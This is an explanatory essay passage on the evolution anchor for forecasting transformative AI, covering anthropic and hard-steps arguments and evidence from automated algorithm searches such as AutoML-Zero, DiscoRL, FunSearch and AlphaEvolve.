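Forecasters usually quote the figure from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra made several estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The largest estimate, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

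Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and if each brain performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 2×10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16. Multiplying the rate by the time gives 10^41 FLOP, or twice that without the rounding.

This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is partly coincidental. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figure implies about 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the total would be about 10^43 with Shulman and Bostrom's larger number of neurons.

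*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes a check based on energy rather than on counting animals. The researcher Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. After rough deductions for the inefficiency of real organisms and for energy that evolution never used, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt instead assumed that living things compute as efficiently as the human body or brain, and got 2×10^40 and 6×10^40 FLOP. They regard these as conservative limits, since most organisms probably compute less efficiently than humans do. However, energy limits only how much computing the animals did, and simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself.

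The anchor is about 14 orders of magnitude above the largest known training run, down from 18 when Cotra wrote. The gap has narrowed faster than Cotra's report implied. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, finds that the report underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power.

By Cotra's figures, training GPT-6 Astra took about as much computation as a hundred seconds of animal evolution. Cotra made a similar comparison for AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training amounted to less than a second of evolution, which should have made it no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Machine learning had also learned to recognize objects and control movement well with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra therefore estimated about a 10% chance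 that AI developers using 2020 algorithms would need more computation than the anchor. Cotra thought 25% was defensible but saw no good case for 50%.

Language models learn from text written by people, so they get some of evolution's results without repeating the computation that produced them. AI developers already have this text, so it is fair to count the resulting reduction in the computation they need.

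### What could make a repeat cheaper

Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other traits. For example, evolution produced the chemistry that powers cells, which engineers don't need because they can plug in a computer. Much of the selection also came from contests between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom note that Legg argued in 2008 that people could repeat the relevant part of evolution with far less computation, because nervous systems evolved recently.

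Even among animals with brains, selection often worked against intelligence. Brains use energy and take time to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Engineers could reward intelligence directly, with tests that get harder in small steps. They could also stop producing mutations that have always been lethal, use what one mutation does to predict the effects of similar ones, and change the search when a population gets stuck on a mediocre design.

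Measuring an animal's abilities with a short test might also take far less computation than simulating its whole life. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search needs, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed.

No one knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from the low end of their corrected range, a saving of 5 orders leaves 3×10^36 FLOP, billions of times the largest run so far. A saving of 10 leaves 3×10^31, still about 30,000 times the largest run. A saving of 25 leaves 3×10^16, less than OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. Even from the high end, a saving of 25 orders would bring the search within reach of today's largest developers.

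The calculation is too uncertain to show whether anyone will be able to evolve an AGI. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

### What could make it more expensive

Animals' brains respond to their surroundings, so a simulation of evolution has to include those surroundings. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that Cotra's estimate left out the computation this requires. Similarly, to train a program to play Go, a computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. Sempere didn't know how detailed a world would have to be to produce intelligence, and suggested a range from the video game Minecraft, which needs roughly 5×10^11 FLOP/s, to a simulation of the whole Earth.

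Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation simulating an environment would add. Running the hardware for Minecraft throughout the evolution of brains would take about 5×10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware for a simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4×10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP, but only because all the animals share one world. If each of Cotra's 10^21 nematodes needed its own world as demanding as Minecraft, the total would be about 5×10^48 FLOP.

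Simulating every atom in the living world and its surroundings would take much more compute. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP, but they consider its assumption of one operation per atom per second far too low. They also report reviewer Jennifer Lin's concern that evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than engineers know how to specify. Nobody has quantified this concern.

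Shulman and Bostrom had already thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. They expected a simple artificial environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning, to work better. This seems right about atomic detail, since an animal's brain can't respond to most of it. It is less certain that a very simple world would be rich enough. Using robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to run in real time, and the search might take millions of years.

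### Why success on Earth proves less than it seems to

Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. People on that planet would look back and see that evolution succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded on every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in places that produce them. If success is that rare, one simulation of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence. People would have to simulate about 10^1000 planets, which would raise the computation required from 10^41 to 10^1041 FLOP.

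The problem doesn't affect most other products of evolution. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth, because people could exist without it. Suppose one theory predicts that 1% of planets with observers also have sonar, and another predicts that all of them do. Finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by a hundred. Finding intelligence here doesn't change the odds between such theories, because every planet with observers must have it.

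### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

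Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing its number. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely. Under SIA, tails is a hundred times as likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the odds are now a hundred to one for heads under SSA and even under SIA.

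Under SSA, the bare fact that humans exist is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under SIA, easy evolution is 10^1000 times as likely as a one-in-10^1000 chance of intelligence evolving, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. Other evidence could favour the hard case by a trillion trillion to one and hardly matter. SIA doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible, though, because we also observe that it arrived late on Earth and see no sign of aliens.

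People who accept SIA can therefore use the evolution anchor with little worry that intelligence evolved here by luck. However, if they gave any initial probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us, they must also be certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues add in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that SIA makes it hard to reject any bizarre theory that supposes enough observers. Forecasters who can't accept these conclusions shouldn't use SIA to defend the anchor.

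*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes a different reply, which Whitmire made about the origin of life. Life on Earth seems uninformative about how easily life starts, because we assign it a probability of 1 either way. Whitmire argues that we should use the probability it had before it happened, which is higher if life starts easily. The same reasoning would make our evolution evidence that intelligence isn't hard to evolve. But it treats Earth as a planet picked in advance, when we are asking about Earth only because we live here.

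### What other animals show

Under SSA, we can still learn from features of Earth's history that observers didn't need. Our existence required intelligence to evolve only in our own ancestors, but several other lineages became clever too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty that bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The line leading to elephants split from ours about 100 million years ago.

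Evolution got from simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's several times on one planet, which would be unlikely if that step took extraordinary luck. This is good evidence against one large class of ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but weaker evidence about the stages before and after.

All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. That ancestor might also have had some inconspicuous feature that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And crows' brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as good chess programs didn't lead to generally intelligent ones.

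The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following, so the lack of a second is limited evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved more than once among our relatives, and that humans may have driven the others to extinction.

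### What the timing shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took roughly as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable. Evolution and the ageing of the Sun are unrelated, so it would be an odd coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long. If it typically took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that on the rare planets where it does evolve, it tends to evolve late.

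On this model, evolution had to get through a few hard steps, each expected to take longer than the habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compared these steps to locks. In his example, people have an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Locks that would normally take one, ten or a hundred hours all take the successful people about the same time, because anyone who took longer failed. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took.

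The time left in Earth's habitable period when humans appeared limits how many hard steps evolution could have needed. If there were n of them, the chance of evolution finishing within the first fraction f of the period, given that it finished at all, is f^n. Humans appeared after about 80% of the period, with 1.1 billion years left. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. With 20 steps it is about 1%, and with hundreds it is practically zero, so evolution can't have needed luck at every stage.

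The model also limits how much evolution could have relied on luck in the last few million years. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that another also occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is under 1%. Erdil goes further in *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and tentatively suggests that apes became humans too quickly for any hard step to have occurred. But the wait for a hard step begins when its prerequisites are in place, which could have been long before the first apes. So one hard step could still separate clever animals from humans, a possibility Shulman leaves open.

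The lucky step could also have come earlier and gone unnoticed. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model of intelligence with two parts, one that natural selection can easily improve and one that appears only by extraordinary luck. Once the lucky part exists, selection improves the other. The fossil record would then show steady progress, with no sign of how improbable the lucky algorithm had been.

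The dates of evolutionary transitions are weak evidence of how hard each one was. We would expect to see the same dates whether a step typically takes 100 billion years or a billion times longer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition should take, allowing expected waits of up to 10^19 years, and then updated on the dates. In a model with three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), their probability that intelligence had more than a 1% chance of evolving in the Earth's lifetime fell from 27% to 0.2%.

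That result depends heavily on the longest waits they allowed. With a limit of about 40 billion years, which they consider unrealistic, there would be a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving. They say that SIA, or the discovery of a second independent origin for one of the transitions, could overturn their conclusion.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose an alternative to the hard-steps model in which no step was especially improbable. Complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only once the Earth's surface became suitable, for instance once the air contained enough oxygen. On this account, we live near the end of the habitable period because the planet became suitable for us only then. Steps that seem to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or being blocked by the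 first. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but if they are right, the evolution anchor needs little or no correction for luck.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their own model in which intelligence could not evolve until oxygen was available. Fast transitions were more plausible in this version, but intelligence was still probably extremely rare. The dates are consistent with both accounts, so we can't use them to decide between the two.

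In the most recent contribution, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose that the two great obstacles were instead the genetic code and symbolic language. Each is a code that is useless without something to interpret it. The genetic code specifies the molecular machinery that reads it, so neither could become established without the other. They conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck.

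Even if they are right, the bottlenecks may not hold back AI developers, who already have programming languages, computers that run them and an enormous amount of human writing. Much of the luck in the other models may not matter to developers either. Even if the origin of life was a one-in-a-trillion event, AGI is no harder to find, because nobody has to create a cell first. The only luck that matters for the anchor is luck in finding the brain's algorithms.

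### Converting luck into compute

If luck did play a part, multiplying the anchor by the number of planets that failed for each one that succeeded usually overcorrects for it. A commenter replying to Erdil pointed out that one longer search is much more useful than many separate ones, since it can build on what it has found.

Erdil used the hard-steps model to estimate the difference. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing N hard steps in time T grows as T^N. With ten steps, doubling the time makes success about a thousand times more likely. Hanson's model of how alien civilizations spread implies that roughly one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilization. To make up for those odds, a simulation has to run about 10^(20/N) times as long. That is a factor of 100 for ten steps, about 2,000 for six, and 10^20 for one. Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction at up to six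 orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP.

The weak point is the estimated odds of one in 10^20, which come from a speculative model of aliens. If the true odds were one in 10^1000, the bound on compute would rise by 100 orders of magnitude, even assuming ten hard steps. Erdil conceded that the odds could be arbitrarily small in an infinite universe.

Moving the anchor by a few orders of magnitude has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Suppose the compute needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the largest run so far and the anchor. With the anchor at 10^41, there are 14 orders to cover, so the next tenfold increase has about a 7% chance of being enough. With the anchor at 10^47 the chance is 5%, and at 10^60 it is 3%. All three are far higher than the one in 3,000 chance in the earlier example of blind search. If evolution's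 success was a one-in-10^1000 accident and the anchor belongs at 10^1041, the chance drops to 0.1%.

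## Checking the claim against automated searches for learning algorithms

Nobody can rerun natural evolution, so researchers have to guess how common workable algorithms were among the possibilities and how much better than random the search for them was. On smaller problems, they can measure both by having a computer search for learning algorithms and counting how often it succeeds. In the clearest experiment, acceptable programs were as rare as one in a trillion, but a guided search found them tens of thousands of times faster than a random one. Ten times the compute made success several times more likely, and a few improvements to the search method helped about as much.

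### A search that starts from school mathematics

Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built *AutoML-Zero* to find whole learning algorithms with as little human help as possible. Each candidate is a short program in three parts. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory using the right answer. Each line applies one of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives. Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. A candidate can do this only if its own instructions calculate that direction.

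The scorer trains each program on a few small tasks and then tests it on fresh examples. In the main experiments, each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, using tiny photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10. To save compute, Real and colleagues first reduced each picture to between 8 and 256 numbers. One processor core could then score 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

The guided search imitates evolution. It keeps a population of programs, usually between 100 and 1,000, and repeats the same cycle:

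1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the best of them.
3. Usually, change the copy at random, by adding or deleting a line, rewriting one of the three parts, or altering one detail of a line.

### Counting the acceptable programs

To measure density, Real and colleagues generated programs at random and counted as acceptable those that did better than a hand-designed algorithm. In the easiest task, linear regression, the answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs, and about one program in 10^7 was acceptable. They tried four variants, some of which added a constant to the sum or required the whole algorithm instead of only the Learn part. At their rarest, acceptable programs were about one in 10^12.

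The density must be even lower in the full space, because for these tests Real and colleagues removed every operation that a known solution didn't need and gave each part the same length as in that solution. Random search would have found nothing without these restrictions.

Real and colleagues then gave evolution the same number of tests as random search. Evolution succeeded five times as often on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. In a later post on *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Chen Liang put the advantage in such sparse spaces at a factor of tens of thousands. The ratio of evolution's success rate to random search's is g in the formula (C / c) × d × g. The experiment slightly understates g because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per evolutionary run.

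If the larger figure applies to the hardest of the four tasks, we can work out the number of tests per success:

| Task | Density, d | Guidance, g | Tests per success, random | Tests per success, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 in 10^7 | 5 | 10 million | 2 million |
| Hardest variant | 1 in 10^12 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 trillion | 10 to 100 million |

Random search needed 100,000 times more computation for the hardest task than for the easiest, while evolution needed only 5 to 50 times more. Evolution could build on partly successful programs, which random search ignores. All four tasks are closely related, though, and the trend may not hold for other kinds of problems.

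### Rediscovering neural networks

The next tasks used data generated by small neural networks with random internal weights. Random search no longer found any solutions, but evolution on 1,000 cores did. When the scorer used a single task, the winning program had the right weights written into its code. That shortcut stopped working with as many as 100 tasks, each needing different weights. The search then found a two-layer neural network that learns its weights by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in neural networks.

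This is an impressive result, but Real and colleagues had narrowed the search considerably by allowing only the operations that such a network uses and fixing the program's length at 33 lines.

The largest experiment removed most of these hints. Programs started empty and could grow to 87 lines, with 58 operations available for predicting and learning. Each run used 10,000 cores for five days. At the speeds given above, that comes to between 9 and 43 trillion candidates per run, many of them duplicates. If a core performs 10^10 FLOP per second, a run took about 4×10^19 FLOP, roughly twice the training compute of OpenAI's first GPT model.

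In 13 of 20 runs, the search found a program that beat a simple hand-designed neural network on new pairs of picture types. The best program classified full-sized pictures with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear method. It also beat both on three other picture collections. Its code added noise to the inputs, rescaled the gradients and combined the weights from different stages of training, all of which researchers had already thought of.

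Real and Liang acknowledged that they hadn't yet evolved a fundamentally new algorithm. They expected faster hardware to let people search more inclusive spaces and get better results, which is almost exactly Legg's first effect. The existing space couldn't express convolution, for example, a standard technique in image recognition, so no amount of compute would have found it there.

### What ten times the compute bought

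Real and colleagues also repeated a simplified version of the search with different numbers of cores. Each run lasted five days and counted as a success if its best program beat a plain neural network. Comparing these runs makes it possible to estimate k, the factor by which ten times the compute reduces the effort of finding an algorithm.

| Cores | Basic search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
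| 10 | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 100 runs |
| 100 | 0 of 100 runs | 10 of 100 runs |
| 1,000 | 0 of 30 runs | 16 of 30 runs |

With the improved search, increasing the cores from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 10% to 53%. A researcher would need on average ten of the smaller runs to get one success, but only about two of the larger ones, so k is about 5. The samples are small, and their margins of error allow a k anywhere from about 2 to 18.

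The larger runs were no better than a series of smaller ones. Ten separate 100-core runs use as much compute as one 1,000-core run, and would produce at least one success 65% of the time. In a shorter set of tests with an easier target, beating a linear method, the improved search succeeded in 3% of runs on one core, 23% on ten and 59% on a hundred, so k fell from about 8 to less than 3. Ten separate 10-core runs would have produced at least one success 93% of the time, so splitting up the compute would have worked better than pooling it. This may be because a search can get stuck, and separate runs allow fresh starts.

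The two columns of the table differ because of four changes to the method. In the improved search, the cores exchanged programs, reused the scores of programs that behaved identically, trained partly on a second collection of pictures, and stopped testing poor programs early. The basic search never succeeded even with 1,000 cores, while the improved one sometimes did with 100. In the shorter tests, the improved search with ten cores did about as well as the basic one with a hundred, so better search methods reduced the compute needed by roughly a factor of ten.

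These are among the few direct measurements of k for anything resembling Legg's claim. They support the claim, since extra compute clearly helped, by far more than the theory of blind search would suggest for a target out of reach. But they apply to one modest target that the search could already nearly reach. We can't use them to estimate how much more compute it would take to find something much better than a small neural network.

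### Spaces that people had already narrowed

Before AutoML-Zero, most automated searches looked only for the layout of a neural network, such as the size of its layers and the connections between them. People supplied the types of layer and the training method. This field, called neural architecture search, became popular after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. A controller network proposed a layout, a GPU trained a network with that layout, and the search used the resulting accuracy to adjust the controller so that it proposed similar layouts more often if they worked well.

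On CIFAR-10, the controller tried 12,800 layouts. Zoph and Le enlarged the best network by hand, and it then misclassified 3.65% of the pictures, compared with 3.46% for the best human design. They also searched for a component of a language model, testing 15,000 of about 6×10^16 possibilities. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous record of 66.0 (lower perplexity means better predictions of text).

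Two surveys differ on how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, while *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days. With 800 GPUs, that is about 11,000 or 22,000 GPU-days.

Architecture searches soon needed far less computing power. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compares methods on CIFAR-10. It lists an early search that used 2,000 GPU-days and reached an error rate of 2.65%, and a later method, DARTS, that used 5 GPU-days and reached 2.76%. Another method, ENAS, needed only about ten hours on one GPU, according to *AutoML*. Much of the reduction came from weight sharing. Instead of training every candidate from scratch, these methods train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, and score each part with the weights it already has. In the formula, c fell by a factor of hundreds, and C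 fell with it. A forecast based only on hardware would have missed this change.

Li and Talwalkar also asked how much the search methods improved on random search. Earlier papers had made this comparison, but on the language task one tested only a single random design and another only eight. Li and Talwalkar gave random search two GPU-days, as much as DARTS used, and stopped unpromising candidates early, which let them try more than 300 designs. The best had a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, but a second attempt reached only 56.5.

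Guidance did make some difference. Zoph and Le found that their controller produced better designs than random search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that on another benchmark, the best of 2,000 random designs averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best design in the whole space, and calls this gap large. Half a percentage point can matter to an engineer, but for estimating density, it matters more that random sampling gets so close to the best design. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that even one random design can do well if people have designed the space well, and that many papers in the field avoid comparing their methods with random search.

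This fits the observation by Real and colleagues that people had already filled such spaces with good designs, so extra compute could add only a little. Narrowing a space can also exclude larger improvements. Li and Talwalkar list a network built from LSTM units, a human design from 1997, with a perplexity of 57.3, which is better than the 64.0 scored by a network of about the same size found by Zoph and Le's search. The LSTM network did better partly because it used DropConnect, a technique that randomly disables connections during training, which Zoph and Le's controller could not choose.

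So success in architecture search is weak evidence that computers can find new algorithms with little computation. Anyone who cites such a result should first check how random search did in the same space. If random search did almost as well, the people who designed the space deserve most of the credit.

### Learning how to learn from rewards

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a more recent paper from 2020, described a search for something closer to a general learning method. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. An update rule determines how the agent changes after each batch of experience. People have always written these rules by hand. One of the best known is temporal-difference learning, which Legg had taken from neuroscience as a hint about AGI. The paper began to explore whether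 a computer could find alternatives to basic ideas like this one.

Its successor is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe in a summary of their article in *Nature*. The update rule in DiscoRL is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. The search works as follows:

1. Many agents play different games. Besides the usual predictions, each agent makes extra ones to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
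2. The meta-network receives the agents' actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for each agent to move towards. Its internal numbers are random at first, so the targets are useless.
3. After the agents have changed, the system measures how well they play. It then calculates how to adjust the meta-network's numbers so that agents taught by it would earn more.
4. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents on new games.

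The search space is all possible settings of the meta-network, and candidates are scored by the agents' reward. The rule changes continuously, so counting candidates isn't meaningful. AutoML-Zero has to make a random change and test whether it helps, but in this method each calculation shows which way to adjust all the settings at once.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the larger of two published rules took 60 hours on 2,048 Google TPUv3 cores. If each core averaged 10^13 FLOP per second, the total was about 4×10^21 FLOP. That is a hundred times as much as an AutoML-Zero run used, but about 200,000 times less than it took to train GPT-6 Astra.

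The search produced the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and the rule also worked on two collections of games that the search had not used. Oh and colleagues then added both collections to the search to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. It also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search.

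The rule improved as Oh and colleagues increased the number, variety and difficulty of the games, and as the agents got more experience. This supports Legg only in part, because only some of the improvement comes from compute. People designed the games, and a wider range of games gives the search better feedback as well as more work to do. In this respect, adding games is like writing a longer sequence of training problems for Solomonoff's machine.

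### How well the learned rule travels

Other researchers have since tested Disco103 under different conditions, with mixed results. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015 that Legg helped develop. DQN scored higher on four of six games and Disco103 on two. The agents were small, received short lists of numbers instead of images, and had 4 million steps to learn, whereas Oh and colleagues had given theirs 200 million.

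*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared Disco103's family of rules with two alternatives in 240 runs on two Atari games. The ranking depended on the game, and even on whether the researchers multiplied all the rewards by a constant. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where agents have to cooperate. In a navigation task, it trailed MAPPO, a hand-designed method, after a short period of training, but overtook it when training lasted eight times as long. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, agents trained with Disco103 earned more than three times as much reward as those trained with MAPPO.

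These tests differ too much from the original ones to disprove DiscoRL's success, but they do suggest that the search produced a rule suited to the kinds of agent, game and training length on which it was scored. Such a rule is useful, but it falls short of a learning method that is better everywhere.

Gaspard also tried to remove the need for human-designed games. In GREMLIN, neural networks with random weights serve as the games, so a computer can generate any number of them. Gaspard kept sixteen in which a standard learning method could beat simple patterns of action, and ran DiscoRL's procedure on them for 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. However, DQN beat it on those six and on most of the generated games.

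Agents in the GREMLIN search took about 225 million steps in total, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. A single run can't show whether the GREMLIN search fell short because of this 150-fold difference, because random games are poor training material, or both. If the same procedure kept improving with more compute, hardware could replace some of the human work on games, which would make Legg's claim considerably stronger. In another successor, *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model drives the search.

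### What a cheap scorer can and can't find

All these searches depended on a scorer that the researchers could write down in advance and run many times.

| Search | Scorer | Approximate compute for one test |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoML-Zero* | Accuracy on small picture tasks | 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds on one core |
| Zoph and Le, pictures | Accuracy after 50 passes through the data | 1 to 2 GPU-days |
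| Li and Talwalkar, random search on text | Perplexity, usually after partial training | 10 minutes on one GPU |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward in games | No separate tests; each agent learned for 20 to 200 million steps |
| Gaspard | Reward in generated games | No separate tests; each agent learned for 100,000 to 1 million steps |

None of these scorers measured general intelligence. A search can also find programs that score well only because the scorer doesn't test for their flaws, such as the program that stored the right weights for a single task. Similarly, some of *AutoML-Zero*'s programs took their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from another quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On larger pictures the value was wrong and performance could drop dramatically, until the researchers found the faulty line and replaced it by hand.

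Stopping tests early can also mislead a search. Li and Talwalkar trained four of the best designs for 3,600 passes through the data, and one that had tied for second after 300 passes finished last.

The choice of tasks also affects which ideas a search finds. When Real and colleagues shortened the training, all 30 runs of *AutoML-Zero* produced programs that gradually reduced their learning rate, a well-known way to train faster. With ten times as much training, only 3 of 30 did. A search for AGI would need tasks that reward the right abilities, and nobody knows which small tasks would do that.

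If only large tests were informative, the search would need much more compute. Evolution needed 10 million to 100 million tests per success on AutoML-Zero's hardest regression task. If a search for AGI needed the same number, and each test took as much compute as training the first GPT model, one success would take between 2×10^26 and 2×10^27 FLOP. That is between a fifth and twice the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. A test the size of the first GPT's training run would almost certainly be too small for us to recognize an AGI algorithm, and finding one is presumably much harder than AutoML-Zero's task of fitting a weighted sum.

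## Checking the claim against searches guided by language models

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and few of the changes helped. Since 2023, researchers have had language models propose the changes instead. The models have learned from human code which changes make sense. One search guided by language models took about two million attempts to solve a problem that random changes had not solved after 50 million. Extra compute still helps such a search, but only if the model has some chance of proposing a solution. Extra compute also produces more programs that score well without solving the problem.

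### A loop of proposing and scoring

Google DeepMind built the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. People write a scorer and a simple starting program. They usually fix the routine parts of the code as a skeleton, so that the search changes only the function that makes the key decisions.
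2. The computer picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The scorer runs the new program. If it works, it joins the pool from which the computer makes its next pick.

Researchers used FunSearch on the cap set problem, in which the task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. The language model was small and fast, and a result typically took about a million samples from it.

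The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares the language model with random changes on a related problem. The search with the language model found a complete solution in two of five runs, after about two million programs. The search with random changes, which the researchers had designed with known solutions in mind, stopped making progress well short of a complete solution, even after more than 50 million programs.

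The skeleton and the loop mattered too. When the researchers removed the skeleton, or kept showing the model only the starting program, all five runs failed.

### AlphaEvolve and AI training

FunSearch's successor is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare with the older system.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the search can change | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
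| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time for one test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours on many chips at once |
| Benefit from a stronger language model | None found | Better results |

AlphaEvolve needs roughly a thousandth as many candidates, but that doesn't reduce the compute for the whole search by the same factor, because developers can use the compute they save to test each candidate more thoroughly. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per test feasible. This matters for Legg's argument because a search for AGI would probably need large tests.

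AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case was 56 years old and needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best existing answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses. Novikov and colleagues had it search for better ways to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips. The multiplication routine then ran 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Those figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for similar work. In other searches, AlphaEvolve sped up a standard component of language models by 32% and found a scheduling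 rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

In these cases, the searches used compute to find algorithms that made more compute available, but the effect was small. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 1% saving equals about two days of growth.

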